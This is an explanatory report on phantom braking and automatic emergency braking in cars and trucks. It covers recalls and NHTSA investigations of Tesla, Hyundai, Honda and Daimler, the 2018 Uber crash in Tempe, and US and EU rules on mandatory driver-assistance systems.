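A car has no terrain map like the F-16's, so it has to find obstacles with its own camera and radar, and it often has only a second or two to act on them. In the summer of 2026, a car in the fast lane of a European motorway braked to a standstill as it approached a tunnel, apparently for no reason. The newly licensed driver behind had kept a normal distance, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) stopped the second car in time. Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026) describes the first car's stop as a likely case of phantom braking.

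### How a car decides to brake

The sensors scan the road many times a second. In each scan, software picks out shapes or reflections that could be objects. It links the ones that persist from scan to scan into a track, from which it estimates where an object is and how fast it is moving. If the object is in the path the car will probably take, the software calculates the time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the object / (speed of the car − speed of the object)

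For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), 60 metres behind a truck doing 20 m/s, will hit it in 6 seconds if neither changes speed. If the truck is standing still, the car will hit it in 2 seconds.

As the time runs down, most systems first warn the driver, and AEB brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Some systems brake lightly before braking hard. The software may also consider the driver's steering and pedal use, because a driver who is already turning or braking has probably seen the hazard.

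Each step can go wrong in its own way:

| Step | What the software estimates | Possible error | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Whether something is there | A shadow looks like an object | Possibly the complaints about Tesla's cruise control |
| Tracking | How fast it is moving | A real vehicle gets the wrong speed | Tesla's 2021 recall |
| Path prediction | Whether it is in the way | An object in the next lane appears to be ahead | Paccar's 2026 recall |
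| Decision | Whether the driver will react in time | The car brakes while the driver is still in control | Hyundai's 2026 recall |

Engineers can filter out many false detections by requiring an object to persist over several scans. This plausibility check takes time, and a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 15 metres during a half-second wait for confirmation.

### Shadows, bridges and misaligned radar

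Camera software has to infer solid objects from patterns of light. According to Infostart, it can mistake a shadow on the road, or the edge of a tunnel or overpass, for an obstacle. Radar is not affected by shadows and measures distance and speed well. But many car radars measure height poorly, so a steel bridge above the road can look much like a stopped vehicle on it. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist* lists tunnels, iron bridges, guardrails and construction zones among the conditions that can interfere with its system.

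A designer could have the software ignore stationary radar reflections, which would remove most false alarms from bridges and signs but make the car worse at detecting stopped vehicles. Even without such a filter, radar has trouble with large differences in speed. Polestar's *Radar sensor limitations* warns that the sensor's ability to detect a vehicle ahead drops significantly when the two vehicles' speeds differ greatly, as when a car on a motorway approaches a stationary queue.

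Some false targets occur at one specific location. In August 2025 Daimler Truck North America wrote to owners about a bridge near Louisville, Kentucky, where Interstate 71 crosses Moser Farm Road. Its *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025) explains that a feature of the southbound bridge could make trucks with the company's Detroit Assurance system brake for a nonexistent hazard. The northbound bridge had no such feature. Daimler had asked the state to fix the problem and advised drivers to avoid the bridge in the meantime. It told those who used it anyway to stay in the far-right lane, where braking was least likely, or be ready to override the braking. Daimler's engineers inspected the site and believed that other manufacturers' systems probably had the same problem there.

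So false interventions depend on where a truck drives. A truck that crosses the Kentucky bridge every day may brake there repeatedly, and if several equipped trucks cross together, they may all brake at the same spot.

A car parked on the outside of a bend can trigger phantom braking. Just before the driver turns the wheel, the parked car is straight ahead, and the time to collision may be very short. The driver knows the road curves and is about to steer, but software that predicts the car's path from its current steering angle cannot distinguish this driver from one who has fallen asleep.

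Errors also occur when the radar points slightly the wrong way, for instance after a knock to the bumper. A misalignment of 1 degree shifts the apparent position of an object 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres to the side. A misalignment of 2 degrees shifts it by 3.5 metres, almost the width of a US motorway lane, so a vehicle in the next lane can appear to be directly ahead.

In November 2026, Paccar recalled trucks that could have the wrong setting for their radar's position. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that software in more than 6,000 new Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks could fail to save its settings. The software then used a default position further to the left than the radar's real one, and could mistake stationary or slow objects in the left lane for vehicles in the truck's way. A range check would not have caught this, because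 the default is a plausible position for a radar. By 4 November Paccar knew of eight reports and no injuries. It estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault, which would be six or seven trucks, so either some trucks generated more than one report or the estimate is too low.

Comparing a camera with a radar can catch many of these errors. The two sensors fail for different reasons, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two identical vanes on an aircraft. But a car that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle will miss some obstacles that only one can detect. AEB cannot switch itself off at every disagreement, as the new MCAS does, because cars need AEB far more often than aircraft need MCAS.

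### Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control

Drivers use the term phantom braking for unexpected braking by two different systems. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chose and slows down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. It works only when the driver has switched it on, and it brakes many times on an ordinary trip, usually gently and without an alarm. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) runs in the background whether or not the driver is using cruise control. It should act very rarely, but it can brake hard when it does.

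Only automatic emergency braking (AEB) is strictly a machine backstop, because a driver who uses cruise control has handed over part of the driving. An unnecessary slowdown by cruise control still overrides the driver, who asked for a steady speed. Designers can let cruise control act on weaker evidence than AEB because a gentle slowdown usually does little harm.

The distinction also matters to drivers at the time. On the Teslas discussed below, AEB sounds an alarm and displays a warning when it brakes. A driver whose cruise control slows the car may get no such alert, and has to work out whether the software has detected something they missed.

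### Tesla's two problems

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its Tesla investigation on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure three days later. The investigation covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It examined only braking by cruise control, including cruise control within the driver-assistance packages Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

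According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), in the typical complaint a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla 25,731 reports. Without duplicates, these came to 25,900, and none involved a collision.

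NHTSA did not determine the cause. Tesla switched in mid-2021 from combining radar and camera data to using cameras alone, and the agency found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition". Radar may previously have shown the road to be clear when the camera mistook a shadow for an obstacle. NHTSA does not make this claim, and radar also produces false targets.

Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce phantom braking. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said it had not ruled out a safety defect. It can take up the matter again.

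The absence of collisions is stronger evidence than the fall in reports. Drivers may stop complaining because they are used to the braking or have learned to keep a foot near the accelerator, but a driver whose car was hit from behind has good reason to complain. But the agency took more than four years to reach this conclusion, by which time the newest of these cars were about four years old.

Tesla fixed a separate fault affecting AEB within two days. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla sent a software update late on 23 October 2021 to 11,728 cars whose owners were testing an early version of Full Self-Driving. When a car woke from a standby mode that left one of its two main chips asleep, the chips could lose contact. The neural networks that interpret the video then ran less consistently and could output a "negative object velocity" for other vehicles.

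This presumably means that a vehicle driving ahead appeared to be coming towards the car. Suppose, for illustration, that two cars are 60 metres apart and both travelling at 30 m/s. They won't collide at those speeds. If the rear car's software wrongly gives the front car a velocity of −10 m/s, it calculates a closing speed of 40 m/s and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, so the rear car brakes. The software has detected a real object in the right place and got only its velocity wrong. A plausibility check might catch such an error, because no car can go from 30 m/s forwards to 10 m/s backwards between two video frames.

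The remote update put the fault into thousands of cars overnight, and Tesla began to receive reports the next morning. Within hours it stopped the update from reaching more cars, and either switched off collision warnings and AEB on the affected ones or put them back on older software. By evening its engineers had reproduced the fault, and on 25 October they started to send out a corrected version, also remotely. Tesla received 39 reports and knew of no crashes. To stop the false interventions, it left some owners without AEB for about a day, accepting that their cars would not brake automatically in a real emergency.

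### Braking earlier than the driver expects

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their emergency braking could activate earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) attributes this to "conservatively tuned" camera software. There may well have been a vehicle ahead that the driver did not yet consider a danger, so this was not necessarily phantom braking in the strict sense.

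Hyundai had received 376 reports by late April. Four described crashes in which a closely following vehicle rear-ended a Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. The company began investigating after an owner's complaint in January 2025 and reproduced the braking twice that June. In March 2026 it proposed a service campaign to NHTSA, and in May, after the agency responded, it decided on a recall.

Hyundai's remedy is new camera software, tuned "to better align with operator expectation" about when to brake and how close to get. In effect, the cars now need more evidence before they brake, but Hyundai does not estimate in its report how much later they might brake in a real emergency. Drivers' expectations are also an imperfect guide to when to brake, since some of the people AEB is meant to protect habitually follow too closely.

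VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and business owners, accepts that automatic emergency braking may react correctly in a technical sense, but argues that an experienced driver would often brake more gently, Infostart reports. It advises drivers to switch the systems off temporarily in crowded or chaotic traffic. That seems like bad advice for most people, since dense traffic is presumably where many of the crashes these systems prevent would have happened. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied more than 160,000 crashes and found that front crash prevention systems cut rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

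Honda has faced complaints for longer than Hyundai. NHTSA began investigating Honda's CR-V and Accord in February 2022 and upgraded the investigation in 2024 to an engineering analysis, the last step before it can seek a recall, according to Associated Press' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints. The upgrade widened the investigation from 1.7 million to 2.99 million vehicles, and Honda knew of 1,991 possibly related reports, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. Across all its sources, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related.

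A second engineering analysis, opened in January 2025, covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Honda told the agency that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. But many customers said Honda dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. If such braking is normal for the system, teaching customers more about it would not stop the braking.

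In April 2026 a jury found for Honda in a class action over phantom braking. By then, the Miami Herald reports, the case covered only the emergency braking system in the 2017–2019 CR-V and the 2018–2020 Accord. On 24 July Honda announced a software update for the same models and years. Its bulletin for technicians, *Product Update* (2026), stated that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" because of "software programming issues". A week later Honda issued a second version of the bulletin without those phrases. Honda now described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how strongly the car slows down, and made clear that the update covered adaptive cruise control and lane-departure functions as well as emergency braking.

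The first wording is close to an admission that the software was at fault, but it does not establish that the fault was legally a safety defect. Honda calls the campaign a product update, not a recall. In *Product Update*, a message to dealers, Honda's recall manager expected the company to start notifying owners in late August (Blank, 2026). Both NHTSA investigations appear to still be open, and neither has led to a recall.

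In its investigation of the CR-V and Accord, NHTSA asked Honda which driver actions cancel the braking, and whether drivers must fully release the accelerator before they can use it to override the system. Honda's answer is confidential. A release requirement could matter a great deal, because a driver travelling at a steady speed already has a foot on the accelerator. Pressing harder would not cancel the braking, and few drivers would think to lift their foot first.

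### Emergency braking in heavy trucks

The most serious reports are in NHTSA's investigation of Daimler trucks, which covers about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. The agency opened it in May 2023 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 23 October 2025. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The agency says the reports may relate to the alleged defect, so it has not established that false braking caused the death.

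Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. That may well be true, but typical activations are little guide to the danger of the rare long ones. A truck also blocks the view of the road, so a driver behind a trailer can react only to the trailer, whereas a driver behind a car can often see through or past it whether there is a hazard ahead.

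The trucks came with one of four braking systems. Three were versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance, which failed at similar rates, according to NHTSA's analysis. The fourth, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years. Since the trucks were otherwise the same, this is better evidence of a difference between the systems than a comparison between manufacturers would be. However, fleets that chose OnGuard may have used their trucks on different roads or reported problems less often. A system that brakes less readily could also have a lower claim rate, and claims about false braking don't measure how many real dangers it misses.

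IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) estimates that warnings and automatic braking could prevent more than two in five crashes in which a large truck runs into the back of another vehicle. Across 62 carriers, trucks with AEB had 12% fewer crashes of all kinds per mile than trucks with neither technology, while trucks with forward collision warnings had 22% fewer. This suggests that a warning, which a driver can ignore if it is false, may provide much of the benefit. It does not show that automatic braking made warnings less effective, because carriers that bought one or the other may differ in many respects.

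### How much room the driver behind needs

Suppose a car loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) in 2 seconds, which is within the range that Tesla drivers reported. The car decelerates at about 3.35 m/s², or 0.34 g. This is much firmer than ordinary slowing in traffic but less than half the deceleration a car can reach in an emergency stop on a dry road.

If the driver behind starts at the same speed and brakes equally hard, but begins later by a reaction time *t*, the second car repeats the first car's movement *t* seconds late. Over the whole episode, the gap shrinks by

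lost gap = speed lost by the car in front × *t*

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, this is 6.7 × 1.5, or about 10 metres. The result does not depend on the initial speed, as long as the front car does not stop. At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), a car covers 10 metres in about a third of a second, so only a driver following extremely closely would hit the car in front. This fits the absence of collisions in the Tesla reports.

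The following table gives the smallest safe gap at 70 mph for this and other cases. The last row assumes that the car in front stops at 0.8 g and that a truck behind it can manage only 0.5 g:

| What the vehicle in front does | Gap needed with a 1.5 s reaction | Gap needed with a 2.5 s reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loses 5 mph | 3 m | 6 m |
| Loses 15 mph | 10 m | 17 m |
| Loses 20 mph | 13 m | 22 m |
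| Stops, and the driver behind brakes equally hard | 47 m | 78 m |
| Stops, with a truck behind that brakes less hard | 84 m | 116 m |

At 70 mph, a driver who keeps the commonly recommended two-second gap is 63 metres behind the car in front. That is plenty if the car ahead only slows down. If it stops, 63 metres is enough for an alert driver, but not for one who takes 2.5 seconds to react, or for the truck.

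The danger of false braking depends heavily on how long it lasts, which the driver in front can limit. If that driver presses the accelerator after one second and the braking stops at once, the car loses only 7.5 mph, and the driver behind needs only 5 metres. But the driver in front has to be sure within that second that the road is clear.

### Why complaint counts do not give a rate

It is tempting to divide the number of reports by the number of vehicles:

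| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 2,990,000 | 1,991 (Honda's count only) | 0.7 | 47 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 |

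Tesla's rate of false-braking reports is about 40 times Hyundai's, but the two rates are hard to compare because the Tesla reports concern cruise control, the Hyundai reports concern emergency braking, and the vehicles had been on the road for different lengths of time. If NHTSA had counted only the 1,182 complaints it received itself, Tesla's rate would be 1.7 per 1,000, close to the rates for the others.

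Nobody knows what share of events drivers report. If Tesla drivers reported one event in 10, 25,900 reports would correspond to about 259,000 events. If they reported one in 1,000, there would have been about 26 million. Calculating a rate also requires the distance the cars drove with the system active, which the complaints do not include. The number of reports is at best a rough minimum for the number of events, and only if every reported braking was unnecessary.

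The share of false braking events that drivers report also changes over time. Complaints to NHTSA about Tesla rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. The agency noted that complaints coincided with the 2021 recall, the opening of its own investigation and press coverage. Publicity may prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, including old ones. This affects crash counts less, because drivers are more likely to report a crash regardless of publicity. For the same reason, the share of reports that mention a crash exaggerates how often false braking leads to one.

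To measure the rate of phantom braking, researchers have to record every braking event over a known distance and check on video whether there was a reason for it. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute did this for NHTSA with 150 trucks between 2013 and 2015. In the study, published as *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, 169 drivers from seven companies used the trucks for their normal work while cameras filmed the road and the drivers' faces. The researchers examined about 6,000 warnings and interventions, including every emergency braking event. The false emergency braking events were much shorter on average than the others, according to Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test*. This supports Daimler's statement that most false activations are brief.

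The trucks covered about 3 million miles without a rear-end crash of the kind the systems are meant to prevent. That is reassuring, but if the true rate were one such crash per million miles, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3 million miles. The study is large enough to estimate how often trucks brake falsely, but far too small to estimate how often false braking kills someone. The systems are also now more than ten years old. NHTSA has another truck field test under way to assess whether interventions are valid and whether their number changes as drivers get used to the system (NHTSA, 2025).

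Manufacturers may already have some of the missing figures. In its Honda investigation, NHTSA asked for any requirements on the false-positive rate and for the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how many real dangers a system detects at each level of false alarms. It also asked how the software identifies false targets and how far out of alignment a sensor can be before the car registers a fault. Honda replied in 2024, but its technical answers are not public. Regulators can set limits on false braking in track tests, but those few staged scenes cannot show how often a car will brake for a shadow or a bridge in everyday traffic.

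## The Uber crash and the US braking rule: how much false braking to accept

Engineers can reduce false braking by making a car wait for more evidence before it brakes. Uber did this in its self-driving test cars, and on 18 March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable.

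In this car, a modified Volvo XC90, the automated system drove and a human monitored it, the reverse of a system that backs up a human driver. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019).

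### How the software classified Herzberg

The software predicted an object's movement partly from what kind of object it was. It changed its classification of Herzberg repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
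| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown Herzberg moving steadily from the left towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

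### One second without emergency braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then held back the planned braking for one second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber used this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would make its prototype brake or swerve violently.

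If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would only slow down gradually and sound an alert, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the alert came too late for her to act.

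The F-16's ground collision system also delays its interventions to avoid false ones, but it acts while the plane can still recover. Uber's software began its delay only once the car needed emergency braking.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much the suppression mattered. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the second began:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
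| --- | --- |
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| At once, building up by 5 m/s² per second to 7 m/s² | about 35 mph |
| At once, building up by 20 m/s² per second to 7 m/s² | about 23 mph |

Without the suppression but with Uber's other limits unchanged, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. The late prediction mattered more, because even under the original limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, with 48 available, if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

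### Volvo's own braking system

The car came from the factory with Volvo's forward collision warning and AEB, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars might have interfered with Volvo's because they used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system working, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the NTSB also concluded that switching off the Volvo systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety.

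After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's warning and braking on during automated driving. It removed the one-second suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

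Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune reports. But the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, and the result doesn't show how often the software would brake falsely elsewhere. False braking remains a problem in driverless cars, according to a study by Missy Cummings of George Mason University that Land Line cites.

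### What the US standard requires

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Congress had ordered such a rule in 2021. Most carmakers had until September 2029 to comply.

Nearly all new light vehicles already have some form of AEB. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The standard therefore matters mainly because it sets how well the braking must work. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes between speeds at which a car must avoid contact in a test and higher speeds at which it only has to brake:

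| Hazard | Must avoid contact in tests at up to | Must brake automatically at up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | 50 mph (80 km/h) | 90 mph |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes too weakly | 62 mph (100 km/h) | 90 mph |
| Pedestrian, in daylight or darkness | 40 mph (65 km/h), less in some tests | 45 mph |

Uber's car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected Herzberg. At that speed the standard requires a car to brake for a pedestrian, but no test requires it to avoid hitting one.

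### The two tests for false braking

Cars also have to pass two tests in which there is nothing to brake for. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, and it can reflect radar strongly even though a car can safely drive over it. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. This checks whether the software can distinguish objects beside the car's path from objects in it.

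A car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. This limit still permits a noticeable slowdown, as a car braking at just under 0.25 g for two seconds loses about 11 mph. Some of the slowdowns Tesla drivers reported would have been within the limit, since losing 10 mph over three seconds takes only 0.15 g.

The tests should catch a crude system that brakes for any strong reflection, which stops manufacturers from meeting the performance requirements simply by making their cars brake at everything. But they cover few of the known causes of false braking:

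| Cause | Would the two tests reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| Shadows on the road | No, neither test includes them |
| A bridge above the road | No, the steel plate lies on the road |
| A parked car on the outside of a bend | No, the test car drives straight |
| A radar with the wrong position setting | Only if the test car has the fault |
| A faulty software update | Only if someone tests that version |

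Even a perfect result is weak evidence of how often a car brakes falsely. If a laboratory drove a car through the gap 1,000 times without any false braking, the usual statistical rule would give it 95% confidence that the car brakes falsely on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 passes. A driver who passes through 20 such gaps a day could still experience false braking about every 17 days. The 1,000 runs would also all involve the same two parked cars on the same track, whereas a real street has vans, trailers, low sun and rain.

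In the earlier invented example, at least 90% of automatic braking is justified if the car brakes falsely no more than once per 950,000 km. To show this rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 2.85 million km of ordinary driving without any false braking. That is feasible, since the trucks in the Virginia Tech field study covered about 4.8 million km.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), the proposal for the rule, describes the two staged tests as a baseline that cannot eliminate false activations. The agency expected manufacturers to do more because their customers dislike false braking. That incentive is real, but it did not prevent the braking problems that led to recalls and investigations of several manufacturers. The tests can exclude some bad designs, but they cannot put a useful upper limit on how much false braking occurs on real roads.

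### No off switch

The standard prohibits a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, except in law enforcement vehicles. A manufacturer may let a control with another purpose also switch AEB off, such as one that selects a towing mode in which the braking would not work safely.

This is the opposite of the approach to the F-16's ground collision system, which pilots can turn off, and also differs from the European rules on speed assistance. An off switch would let drivers disable a system that protects pedestrians and other drivers as well as themselves. But without one, a driver whose car keeps braking at the same bridge can only override each event or take another road, so a low rate of false braking matters more.

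### Lives saved against false braking

NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters article, reports that the agency expects it to cost $354 million a year. That is just under $1 million per life saved, before counting the injuries prevented. NHTSA expects lifetime net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion.

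The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and other manufacturers, considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its president, John Bozzella, warned that unless NHTSA makes substantial changes, cars will brake erratically and manufacturers may stop selling some models. In 2024 he had predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and raise vehicle prices, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

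The warning about false braking has a sound physical basis. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car has to start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would otherwise hit it, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. This time increases with speed. The time needed to steer around the obstacle does not, if the driver can move sideways equally hard at any speed. The following table assumes braking at 0.8 g and a driver who needs to move 2 metres to the side at 0.5 g:

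| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph | 0.9 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 50 mph | 1.4 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 62 mph | 1.8 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |

At 50 mph the car must start braking about half a second before the driver's last chance to steer away. Some drivers would have steered away in time, so the braking will sometimes be unnecessary. At 62 mph the interval is longer, but in that test the driver has already started to brake. The software can use the driver's braking as evidence that the danger is real, which weakens the manufacturers' complaint about the highest speed.

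Nobody has shown how much false braking the standard would add, or how many people that braking would kill. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so the added false braking would have to kill about one person per 8 billion miles to cancel out the estimated 360 lives saved each year. No track test or field study could measure a rate that low, so regulators would have to look for it in crash records after the cars were on the road. Manufacturers could strengthen their case by publishing how often their current systems brake falsely, and how much that rises when engineers tune them to meet the standard.

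### The proposed two-year delay

The manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule soon after it came out. In November 2024, NHTSA made small changes, such as clarifying the requirements for warning signals and correcting one pedestrian test, but refused their other requests. The Alliance sued on 17 January 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration ordered a freeze on pending regulations, and the next month the court put the case on hold while the government reviewed the standard.

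On 24 November 2026 NHTSA announced a proposal to delay the automatic emergency braking mandate. Major manufacturers would have until 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small ones until 2032. The headline of the announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled, but the proposal is open for public comment for 60 days after publication, and the original dates stand unless the agency adopts it.

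The agency's reason was that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In the notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would have to stop selling them. It is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests it may change more than the deadline.

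Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the original schedule gave manufacturers more than five years to comply. The group finds it confounding that the Department of Transportation is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

The test results support some delay for cars that can't yet comply, but delaying the rule for every model also removes pressure on manufacturers whose cars could. If NHTSA's estimate is right, two model years of cars that don't meet the standard would lead to about 720 more deaths over the cars' lifetimes. The true figure would be lower, because some manufacturers would improve their systems anyway.

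### The stalled rule for trucks

FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks. NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration proposed a separate rule for them in 2023, which NHTSA said could prevent over 19,000 crashes and save 155 lives a year. The proposal, *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), includes the same two false-braking tests, with the steel plate and the parked cars.

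The agencies were expected to finish the rule in early 2025, but the new administration decided to review it. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reports that the agencies planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026. They had not published it by late November.

Many truck drivers oppose the rule because of false braking. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how Carrie Moore's truck braked for no reason on a snowy highway in Michigan, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told Congress in 2024 that a tanker full of moving liquid has to stop very differently from a trailer full of paper towels.

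Trucks also need to brake earlier than cars. To stop from 50 mph, a truck that can brake at only 0.5 g has to start 2.3 seconds before impact, compared with 1.4 seconds for a car that brakes at 0.8 g. In those 0.9 seconds the driver may react or the vehicle ahead may move away, so a truck that has to avoid the same collisions will more often brake unnecessarily, unless its software predicts better than a car's.

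## European speed assistance and lane keeping: mandatory systems the driver can override

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance compulsory on new cars, but drivers must be able to override each system and switch it off. Each system turns back on the next time the car starts. Under the US braking standard, by contrast, drivers will have no switch to turn off automatic braking, even if their car keeps braking at the same bridge.

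Intelligent speed assistance reads the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both, and reacts when the car exceeds it. The emergency lane-keeping system warns drivers who drift out of their lane and can steer the car back. The conditions for switching off differ:

| | Speed assistance | Lane keeping | Emergency braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off | In whole or in part, with no minimum number of actions | On its own, with at least two deliberate actions | On its own, with a sequence of actions |
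| At the next start | On again | On again | On again |
| Compulsory on new types of car | From 6 July 2022 | From 6 July 2022 | From 6 July 2022 for vehicles ahead, 7 July 2024 for pedestrians and cyclists |
| Compulsory on all new cars | From 7 July 2024 | From 7 July 2024 | From 7 July 2024 for vehicles ahead, 7 July 2026 for pedestrians and cyclists |

Cars with hydraulic power steering had two more years to comply with the lane-keeping requirement.

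A manufacturer may give speed assistance a single off button, but no button may turn off automatic braking and lane keeping together. Drivers must also be able to silence the sounds of those two systems easily without switching off anything else, so a driver who dislikes only the noise doesn't have to turn off the braking.

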